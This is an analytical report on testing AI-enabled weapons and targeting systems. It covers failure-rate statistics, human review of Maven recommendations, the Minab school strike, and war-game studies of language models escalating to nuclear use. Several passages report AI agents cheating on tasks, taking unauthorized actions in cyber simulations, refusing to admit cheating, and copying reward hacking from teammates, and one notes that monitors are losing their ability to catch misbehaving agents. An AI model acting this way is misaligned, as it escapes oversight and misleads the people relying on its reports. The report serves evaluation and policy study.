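Engineers train the Lapwing's classifier to recognize missile launchers instead of writing a rule for it. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the classifier gives the right answers on its example pictures, but those answers may depend on something the engineers never noticed, such as pale sand behind every launcher. In a green field, the classifier might then miss launchers or report launchers that aren't there. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous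 Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that such "black box" components lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios."

Enemies make the problem worse because they choose some of the conditions. If they find that a striped tarpaulin hides a launcher from the classifier, they will put one on every launcher. A failure rate averaged over a random mix of conditions is a poor guide to how often the weapon will fail against an enemy who keeps choosing the conditions it handles worst.

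Retraining can also make old results obsolete. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI-enabled systems, tells testers to expect that the same training data can produce different models on different runs. They must also consider whether shrinking a model to fit a weapon's computer changes how it performs. The manual requires test data that developers never see, including examples unlike the training data, because a classifier could otherwise do well just by being tuned to the test.

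### What a clean record proves

Suppose testers fly the Lapwing *n* times and it never attacks the wrong object. If its true failure rate is *p*, and each flight is independent of the others, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers can then calculate how high *p* could be before a clean record became very unlikely, which by convention means a chance of less than 5 percent. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives

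*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

After 300 flights without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is just under 1 percent. A weapon that fails on average once in 100 flights would complete 300 without a failure only about 5 percent of the time, so testers can reasonably claim that the Lapwing fails less often than that, but not that it never fails.

The table applies these bounds to 13,000 uses, about the number of strikes in the American campaign against Iran. The last column assumes testers have 30 days.

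| Clean trials | Failure rate is below | Expected failures in 13,000 uses, at most | Trials per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | about 640 | 2 |
| 300 | 1% | about 130 | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 13 | 100 |
| 39,000 | 0.008% | about 1 | 1,300 |

The third column gives upper limits, not predictions. A weapon with 300 clean trials might go on to make no mistakes, but the trials alone cannot rule out an average of 130.

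With one failure, testers need about 470 trials instead of 300 to support "below 1 percent." Requiring zero failures would also reject many good weapons. A Lapwing with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, would get through 300 flights without a failure only 22 percent of the time. Officials should therefore decide before the trials how many flights there will be and how many failures they will accept. Otherwise, a program office might keep flying until it had a good run and then stop.

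The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred pictures of one truck taken on one afternoon, for example, are closer to one independent trial than to 300.

The definition of one use matters just as much, because a weapon can have a low error rate per vehicle seen but a high error rate per attack. If a Lapwing mistakes one vehicle in 1,000 for a launcher and passes over 500 other vehicles before it reaches a launcher, there is a 39 percent chance that it will attack one of them first.

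### A new version every month

Hegseth's 30-day rule applies to frontier models, but munitions software can change just as quickly. If a new Lapwing classifier arrives every 30 days and each version needs its own 3,000 clean trials, testers must run 100 a day. At forty minutes a flight, that is about 67 hours of flying every day, so several aircraft would have to fly at once.

A single bound on the failure rate across all conditions could hide a serious weakness in one of them. Suppose the army wants a separate bound for each combination of four terrains, three kinds of weather and five enemy tactics, which makes 60 combinations. Showing a failure rate below 1 percent in each takes 18,000 trials without a failure, or 600 a day, and showing a rate below 0.1 percent takes 180,000, or 6,000 a day.

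Even with 18,000 trials, some combinations could pass by luck. If the true failure rate were 1 percent in all 60 combinations, about three would still show no failures. To be 95 percent confident that all 60 had failure rates below 1 percent, testers would need about 706 trials of each without a failure, or more than 42,000 in total. No test range could fly that many every month, so any practical plan has to replace some flights with other evidence.

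### Ways to need fewer trials

**Simulation.** A computer can run a million virtual searches overnight, and the Pentagon's guidebook recommends using simulation extensively alongside live trials. The results apply to the real world only if the simulator reproduces whatever makes the weapon fail. Suppose that 1 percent of real searches involve something the programmers left out, such as a new kind of netting, and that the Lapwing fails in half of those. Its true failure rate is then at least 0.5 percent, even if a million virtual runs produce no failures. Testers can check a simulator by using it to predict the results of live flights, but only for conditions they can stage.

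Evidence from earlier versions can reduce the amount of testing an update needs. Suppose an updated classifier is either good, failing once in 10,000 uses, or bad, failing once in 100. Testers who start with even odds need 296 trials without a failure before the chance that it is bad falls below 5 percent. If experience with past updates justifies starting with 90 percent confidence that it is good, they need only 76.

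*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a more cautious version of this method for self-driving cars. Prior confidence can reduce the testing to a feasible amount, but the new trials must all use the same version of the software. The army could therefore carry over some confidence from the old Lapwing classifier but could not add the old classifier's clean flights to the new one's total. The method also assumes that the new version resembles the old ones, so confidence gained from routine retraining would mean little after a switch to a different type of model.

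A failure can undo much of this saving. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that, under some cautious assumptions, no amount of failure-free operation can support the original claim after a system has failed.

If the army restricts the Lapwing to desert and to two of the three kinds of weather, the 60 combinations fall to ten. Testers can then show a rate below 1 percent in each with 3,000 clean trials in total, run at 100 a day as before. This reduction is the easiest to justify because nobody has to guess how the weapon would behave in a forest. But it assumes that commanders will respect the limits when a target appears just outside them.

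Engineers can enforce some limits with "runtime assurance," in which a simpler program monitors the complex one and intervenes when it exceeds a limit. Such a program can reliably stop a Lapwing at the edge of its search box, because position is easy to measure. It would help much less with an unfamiliar disguise, because it would have to recognize the disguise, which the classifier may already be failing to do.

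### The Patriot in 2003

The best-documented failure of an automated weapon involved an older kind of software that followed rules written by engineers. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft after the system classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review for the Army Research Laboratory, reports that American Patriot units fired on nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war, so 18 percent of the engagements were mistakes. The error rate is far lower as a share of all the times the units observed friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot fire units, which meant that the units may have made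 millions of such observations. If they made two million, the error rate was one in a million. Even so, the two mistakes killed three people. Testers would need about three million trials without a mistake to show a rate that low.

More trials might not have prevented the deaths, however, because earlier ones had already exposed the problem. Hawley found that operational tests had shown the software could misclassify aircraft, but developers did not fully fix it and crew training did not include the warnings. Patriots with simulated missiles had friendly-fire problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002, according to CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?*. In one exercise, real missiles would have destroyed a formation of four F-16s. The Defense Science Board also found that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had gathered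 the support to fix it.

The Army had assumed that crews would catch the software's errors but never tested that assumption. In the Tornado case, the crew had less than ten seconds to decide, and the Army had trained its crews to trust the machine. If the army was counting on a supervisor to stop bad attacks by the Lapwing, a trial of the classifier alone would repeat this mistake. The trial would have to include the supervisor, working under the fatigue and time pressure of a real operation.

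The Army later tested new Patriot software meant to correct many of these faults. Hawley, whose team took part, reported that friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent." The crews also had too little training for the test to show clearly whether the new software helped. But the request to release the software mostly left out the problems with training and human performance. The main failure with the Patriot was therefore in acting on test results, and better statistics would not have fixed it.

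### What recent trials have shown

Public accounts of trials in 2025 and 2026 rarely give both the number of attempts and the number of failures. In August 2025, Reuters reported on a US Navy test of autonomous boats off California in which one boat stalled and another crashed into it while officials were trying to fix a software fault. The test was useful because it exposed a fault before combat, but readers can't calculate a failure rate from one collision without knowing the total number of runs.

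A successful demonstration proves less about reliability than it seems to. The February 2026 flight in which Anduril's YFQ-44A switched between two companies' autonomy software was good evidence that both programs could work on one aircraft. But a single trial without a failure supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 95 percent. The armed forces may have much better figures, but the Pentagon's operational test office took its unclassified annual reports offline this year, so outsiders have even less information.

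### General-purpose models

Language models are harder to test than the Lapwing's classifier because they do many tasks and can fail at each in different ways. The Pentagon's December 2024 manual on testing AI-enabled systems did not cover generative AI. The department planned to add it once the test procedures had matured.

Civilian testers have better public data. In early December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. The worst result was 62.8 percent, for Google's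 Gemini 3.8 Flash. These are estimates from fairly small samples, so the uncertainty can be wide. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

Multiplying these rates by 13,000 strikes would not give a valid estimate of military failures. Gray Swan tests whether an agent does a job honestly, not whether it can tell a launcher from a crane truck, and no officer reviews the agent's work in the test before it counts. The military equivalent might be an agent that has to verify 200 targets by morning and marks them all as verified without checking. The tracker doesn't measure how often that would happen. But the gap between models matters now that the Pentagon can choose among several vendors, because a good result for one vendor's model is poor evidence about another's.

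A good result for an older model may not carry over to its successor either. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that GPT-6 Astra took unauthorized actions in simulated cyber evaluations more often than two earlier OpenAI models had. In July, AISI had reported that all five frontier models it tested for cheating on cyber tasks did cheat, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026). A testing team therefore cannot rely on a model's own account of how it reached an answer.

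When trials cannot cover every situation, the natural fallback is to monitor the system in use and block bad actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the institute dated December 2, found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent were weakening, some faster than expected. The report covers frontier models working as agents, so the finding applies much more to a language model that plans strikes than to the Lapwing, because an image classifier produces no written reasoning for a monitor to read.

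The assumption that failures are independent can also be wrong when systems work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and found that agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. A tester who tested agents one at a time would badly underestimate how often the group cheated. Drones that exchange only their positions have no obvious way to copy cheating like this, but language-model agents that share plans and messages do. Testers can account for this by testing the whole group and counting each group exercise as one trial, though this makes trials more expensive and leaves fewer of them.

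### Safer than what?

The number of trials needed depends on the standard the weapon has to meet. Directive 3000.09 leaves that standard open, calling only for "acceptable levels" of failure.

No finite number of trials can show that a weapon never fails, so requiring that proof amounts to a ban. People who object to machines killing at all may accept a ban. For everyone else, perfection is a poor standard because armies already use weapons that sometimes hit the wrong target.

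Kane and Chaudhry prefer a human benchmark, which Maven clearly failed in the Army's 2024 test against analysts. The comparison suits any proposal to remove a person from a decision, but testers have to measure the people too. If crews err in 2 percent of cases and the machine in 1 percent, testers need about 1,800 trials of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Even with equal error rates, the machine could be more dangerous, because a thousand Lapwings running the same classifier could all make the same mistake on the same morning, while mistakes vary somewhat between human crews.

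Advocates of fielding first would compare the new weapon with whatever troops would use without it. This can greatly reduce the testing needed. If artillery hits the wrong place in 5 percent of comparable missions, 59 trials without such an error are enough to show that the Lapwing does better. This is the right comparison for a commander who has to attack that launcher anyway. But it requires an accurate error rate for the artillery, which armies may not have, and it can mislead if troops would use the Lapwing on missions where they would never have fired artillery.

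The Patriot's record in 2003 looks different under each standard. It was not perfect. Compared with having no missile defense, it did very well, since none of the nine ballistic missiles it engaged caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Comparing it with human performance would require knowing whether crews with better information and more control could have stopped those missiles without shooting down the two aircraft, which the Army never tested. The Defense Science Board evidently thought such crews could do better, because it recommended giving operators more control over the system.

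## Can people check AI recommendations at wartime speed?

The Army assumed that Patriot crews would catch the software's mistakes, and much of today's military AI depends on the same assumption. Even a mediocre decision-support system may do little harm if its user examines each recommendation properly, but if the user approves whatever appears on the screen, the system is little different in practice from an autonomous weapon.

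### From sensor data to a strike

The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built for Project Maven, a Pentagon effort begun in 2017. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* and a Washington Post report carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) describe the main steps:

1. The software puts data from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. The version used by US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024.
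2. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts confirm or reject the label.
3. Language models summarize reports and look for patterns across thousands of detections.
4. The system suggests targets, gives their coordinates and ranks them by importance.
5. Legal advisers review the nominated targets, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves them.
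6. An algorithm ranks the available aircraft and other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. A user picks one and orders the attack.
7. Operators watch the result through the same sensors, and AI tools help to assess it.

People can catch an error when they confirm a label, approve a target or order a strike. The later checks depend partly on the earlier ones, because a commander mostly sees what analysts have already confirmed. The last check, the order to strike, may be disappearing. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that Palantir representatives told Janes, a defense publisher, that parts of the company's software can connect a sensor to a weapon automatically once an operator approves a target. In trials, a soldier gave that approval on a phone or tablet.

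In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the older cell. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without a loss of rigor, but it does not report how many bad targets either cell let through.

### The campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Kane and Chaudhry write that U.S. Central Command used Maven and Claude to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Other accounts describe more than 1,000 targets struck in that time, which is a different claim because some of those targets could have been listed years earlier. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the total struck at about 6,000 after 13 days. The total reached 13,000 after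 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

The Pentagon has been more open about using AI than about how well it worked. Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools cut processes from hours or days to seconds, and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." In May the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping to conduct strikes across the whole campaign. Classified use of the system rose 89 percent in a month, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026). But the Pentagon would not give specific examples of what the software had produced, and Al-Monitor (2026) reported that neither it nor Palantir would comment on Maven's performance. The usage figures show that staff relied heavily on the system, but they don't measure how carefully anyone checked it.

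Claude's role is also disputed. The Post's sources said that pairing it with Maven had turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but does not create targets directly.

### Minutes per target

A day has 86,400 seconds, so 1,000 targets a day means one every 86 seconds. If 20 reviewers are on duty at all hours and each target goes to one of them, each reviewer has about 29 minutes per target. Keeping 20 people on duty around the clock takes at least 40 people on twelve-hour shifts. The time shrinks quickly if there are only 20 in total, or if two people must check each target:

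| Reviewers | 1,000 targets a day | 5,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 on duty at all hours | 29 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| 20 in total, on twelve-hour shifts | 14 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| 20 in total, two checking each target | 7 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

The figure of 5,000 comes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* and describes how fast the program can produce targets. American forces are not known to have struck that many on any day of the war.

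These times do not record what happened in Iran, because the number of reviewers is not public. People also did much of the work in advance. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that planners choose fixed sites such as bases long before a war, military lawyers examine the list, and people check each target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. The time limit matters more for mobile launchers, which may move within the hour, and for late additions. One of the Post's sources said planners added hundreds of locations to the Iran list in the weeks before the war.

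What gets past the reviewers depends on three numbers. If a system makes *N* recommendations, a share *e* of them is wrong, and reviewers catch a share *d* of the wrong ones, then

errors that pass = *N* × *e* × (1 − *d*).

If a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 5 percent of them wrong, and reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors, 10 of the 50 errors will be approved. These figures are illustrative, not estimates for Maven. At 5,000 recommendations, the system would make 250 errors, and reviewers would approve 50 of them if they still caught 80 percent. If having a fifth of the time for each recommendation cut their catch rate to 60 percent, they would approve 100. Five times as many recommendations would then lead to ten times as many mistaken approvals.

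### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media have given higher figures.

The building once belonged to a naval base. Satellite images show that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015 and that it had its own entrances by early 2016, but US records still listed it as a military site. An intelligence analyst noticed changes there in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. People reviewed the building several times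 but never corrected the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late.

No published inquiry has traced the deaths to AI. A preliminary military inquiry considered the possibility, and officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have been the cause. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compiled the target list. In October, however, sources involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg, as summarized by EconoTimes, that Maven's recommendations for the first day had included the site, still labeled as military, and that some Central Command staff trusted such recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack.

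These accounts are compatible, since a person's outdated entry may have been the original mistake and Maven may then have passed it on. None of them shows that a more skeptical reader of Maven's list would have spared the school.

The UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, and concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press report in Gulf News. The US government rejects the war crime finding, which concerns the legality of the attack, not the software used to plan it. The general leading the Pentagon's inquiry submitted a first version in April, lawmakers said, and Central Command has held it since, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed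 by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that the Pentagon still had not released any findings by November 26.

Several people who might have caught the error were absent or ignored. According to Common Dreams, three sources told CNN that senior officers had bypassed warnings, for the sake of "expediency," that the target intelligence was out of date. Bloomberg's sources said that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Hegseth had dramatically scaled back the office Congress created to prevent such accidents. It is also unclear whether any commander ordered "target vetting," an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence.

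Extra minutes would not have helped a reviewer whose only evidence was the faulty record. The formula uses a single catch rate, but reviewers catch some kinds of error more often than others. Suppose that, of the 50 errors in the example, 10 come from outdated records and 40 are visible in current images. If reviewers catch 90 percent of the visible errors but only 10 percent of the outdated records, 13 errors pass: 4 visible errors and 9 outdated records. More time might raise the catch rate for visible errors to 95 percent, which would reduce the total to 11. If linking the databases let reviewers catch half of the outdated records instead, the total would fall to 9.

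### The Israeli systems in Gaza

The same question arose earlier about the Israeli army. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published *Lavender*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a program called Lavender that scored Gaza residents on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said that at its peak, early in the war, the program had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. According to the investigation, the army knew from a manual check of several hundred cases that Lavender was wrong about 10 percent of the time. The army denies the claims.

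At 20 seconds each, one person could go through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If a tenth of the names were wrong, 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, and checking only each person's sex would have removed only the women among them. The army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, so the 3,700 figure is not an estimate of deaths.

The army replied that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The officers spoke anonymously, and outsiders cannot check their accounts. But the directives do not show how long analysts actually spent on each target, and the army has not published records of review times or rejections.

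A second system, the Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. The army itself has described this system, and said in 2023 that the goal was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. But a high rate of agreement could mean either that the system is excellent or that analysts have stopped checking its recommendations.

### What experiments have found

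Kane and Chaudhry say automation bias is well documented and worry that language models make it worse by presenting recommendations in fluent prose with exact coordinates. Experiments support the general concern, though most have tested students or members of the public, who don't have a targeteer's training or workload.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, is the largest test in a national-security setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, saw advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias leveled off among those who knew the most. A short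 introductory course might therefore leave officers most prone to the bias. However, the experiment did not assign people to different levels of knowledge, so something else about the experienced participants may explain their results.

*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) tested how people respond to random advice in a simulated drone mission. Participants briefly saw images labeled as enemies or civilians, then had to classify one from memory and decide whether to fire. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, most participants reversed their answers, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent. They had given their own answers before the robot responded, so asking reviewers to write down their view first may not be enough to prevent this. The task was deliberately uncertain, and a trained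 analyst who could look at the image again might give way less often.

In *Developing operator capacity estimates for supervisory control of autonomous vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect simulated missiles in flight toward urgent new targets, supervising 8, 12 or 16 missiles at once. Performance and situational awareness were significantly worse with 16. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance starts to decline when operators are busy more than 70 percent of the time. If that threshold holds for target review, only about 20 of the 29 minutes in the earlier calculation are usable.

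Some remedies have worked in the laboratory. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) that people made fewer automation-bias errors when experimenters held them accountable for overall performance or accuracy. Holding them accountable for other things, such as response time, did not have that effect. That finding is relevant to a department that records delays as risks. In a simulated targeting task, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) compared software that only organized information with software that recommended a decision. When the more reliable versions made a mistake, people's accuracy suffered more if the software had recommended a decision, which Maven does in addition to organizing information.

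An obvious safeguard, explaining to users why a system might make mistakes, can lead them to rely on it too much. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues had students search photographs for camouflaged soldiers with the help of an imperfect detector. Explaining why the detector might err led the students to rely on it more, even when it did not deserve their trust.

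A military could measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting known errors among the real recommendations and counting how many the reviewers reject. It would need a safeguard to stop any planted target from reaching a weapon. Airport screeners already face a similar test, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The Pentagon has published no such figure for Maven, so nobody outside it can assign a measured value to *d*.

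### Unaided targeting also errs

People made deadly targeting errors long before Maven. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's computer system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending. In Somalia, an American strike at El Buur killed a woman and a child. The military's review, which The Intercept published as *Attachment 3-2*, called time the biggest factor because the team had felt pressure to finish quickly. It recommended reminding analysts that accuracy matters more than speed.

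Supporters of AI targeting argue it can relieve this pressure. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. In an eight-hour shift, that leaves about 14 minutes for analysis. If software cut data gathering to half the shift, analysts would have four hours, almost 17 times as much. But commanders can use the time saved to examine each target for longer or to strike more targets. According to CSIS, image recognition has made targeting ten times faster, and an unnamed official credits language models with a further fivefold increase. In this example, each target would still get about 1.7 times as much analysis as before if the number of targets grew tenfold, but only a third as much if it grew fiftyfold.

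Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, told O'Connor that militaries currently use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. Stanley says that he wants people and machines to check each other and that his office tests its algorithms diligently. More staff would also help, but Jack Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career and that even in 2017 he could barely find people for it.

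Software could also do some of the checking. Some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing every target with public services such as Google Maps and sending any anomalies to a person. Reuters found the Minab school in a scan of Iranian business listings. Albergotti reports that the military already has image-comparison tools, which reviewers use when they notice something odd. If such tools ran on every target, the check would not depend on a reviewer noticing something first. If they flagged 100 of 1,000 targets in a day, 20 reviewers on duty at all hours could spend nearly five hours on each. The other 900 would still need at least a brief look, because the tools would not flag a school that appears on no public map.

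Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, thinks the greatest danger is that nobody checks the AI's answer after a strike. Militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, he told O'Connor, "so they don't get them."

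## Do AI systems make escalation more likely?

Human checks matter even more when software advises on whether to widen a war than when it proposes a building to strike. No public record exists of a language model advising a leader in a nuclear crisis. The nearest real incident is the false, AI-assisted intelligence report about a Chinese ship. Researchers have therefore put models into war games and counted how often they escalate, or move the conflict to a more dangerous level.

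### The first experiments

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, tested five language models in a game with eight invented countries. In each game, one model played all eight. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. Each game began in peace, after an invasion or after a cyberattack. Each model played ten games from each of these starting points, for 150 in all.

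The researchers scored each action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. Scores were higher at the end than at the start, but most of the increases were small enough to be due to chance. GPT-3.5 rose the most, from 10.15 to 26.02 in the scenario that opened peacefully. The paper reports this as a 256 percent increase, but the correct figure is 156 percent, because the final score is 2.56 times the first.

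Simulated nuclear attacks were rare. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one, and such attacks made up 0.1 to 0.2 percent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat. About 7 percent of GPT-4-Base's actions were nuclear attacks, and its output once justified an attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." But GPT-4-Base is a raw model, a form that companies do not normally deploy.

The average score can also mislead, because it depends on how many actions a country takes. After the peaceful opening, GPT-4 averaged 9.78 without any violent acts. Llama-2-Chat's countries committed about six violent acts per game and occasionally used a nuclear weapon, but averaged only 4.44 because they took far fewer actions overall.

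Rivera's team had no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play out a fictional standoff between a US carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams in the same game, 80 times for each version of the instructions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

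All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let an AI weapon do the targeting. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less aggressive than the experts when they stated only a team's decision, and closer to the experts when they first wrote out a discussion among the team's members. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference, which suggests that such models may imitate particular leaders poorly.

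### Payne's nuclear crises

The best-known recent study is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Payne, of King's College London, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides announced their intentions, then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities.

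Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of 21 games (95 percent) and strategic nuclear threats in 76 percent. After one side took a nuclear step, the other de-escalated 25 percent of the time. No model chose any of the eight available concessions.

All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, in a scenario about a feared first strike. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower step, and a rule that simulates accidents moved it to the top. The 95 percent figure includes every choice at or above "limited nuclear use" on the ladder. Two of the higher steps are threats or preparations to attack, so a game might count as nuclear use even if neither side fired a nuclear weapon.

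The game's rules explain much of the remaining escalation. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough territorial lead won the game, so a player trying to win had good reason to escalate and little reason to concede. The prompts also encouraged escalation. In the first-strike scenario, the models read that hesitation meant "total annihilation" and that success required "decisive nuclear action."

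Deadlines also seemed to make escalation more likely. GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne suggests that safety training may set a threshold that pressure can overcome. But the games with deadlines also had different plots, some about national survival, which may explain part of the difference.

Payne's games had no human players either. The paper describes Lamparth's models as "significantly more aggressive" than the experts, which overstates that study's findings. Human players also use nuclear weapons in war games. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American war game that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The outcome shocked the players and helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation.

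### The same model in different games

In August 2026, researchers from CSIS and the data company Scale AI tested models with single questions instead of a long game. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models, on topics from arms control to nuclear crises. On the nuclear-crisis questions, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent.

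Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models only the last move of a game. Only their side had nuclear weapons, and the prompt said that launching would win at once, with no retaliation. GPT-5.2 appeared in this experiment and in the two others, with very different results:

| Experiment | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One question about a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
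| Payne, no deadline | Long game against another model | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Shorter game, often with survival at stake | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Last move, with a launch certain to win | 93–100% of runs |

Part of the gap between the first row and Payne's results arises because each game involves many choices. An average game in Payne's tournament had about 16 turns, so the two sides made about 31 choices. If each choice carried a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include it at least once (1 − 0.98^31). The rest of the gap must come from the rules, the prompts and the way each side reacted to the other, so no single percentage can describe how warlike GPT-5.2 is.

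The models' answers also varied when the crisis was essentially the same. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and the models gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 percent). This gap may partly reflect real differences in doctrine, so it is not necessarily a bias.

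Claude Sonnet 4.6's decisions to launch varied with the language of the prompt, which is harder to justify. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40 percent of Touchent's English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. With the English prompt, the rate rose to 93 percent when an instruction to reason in English was added, and was 37 percent with an instruction to reason in Japanese. Five of the other models launched in most runs regardless of language.

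### Changing the prompt or the goal

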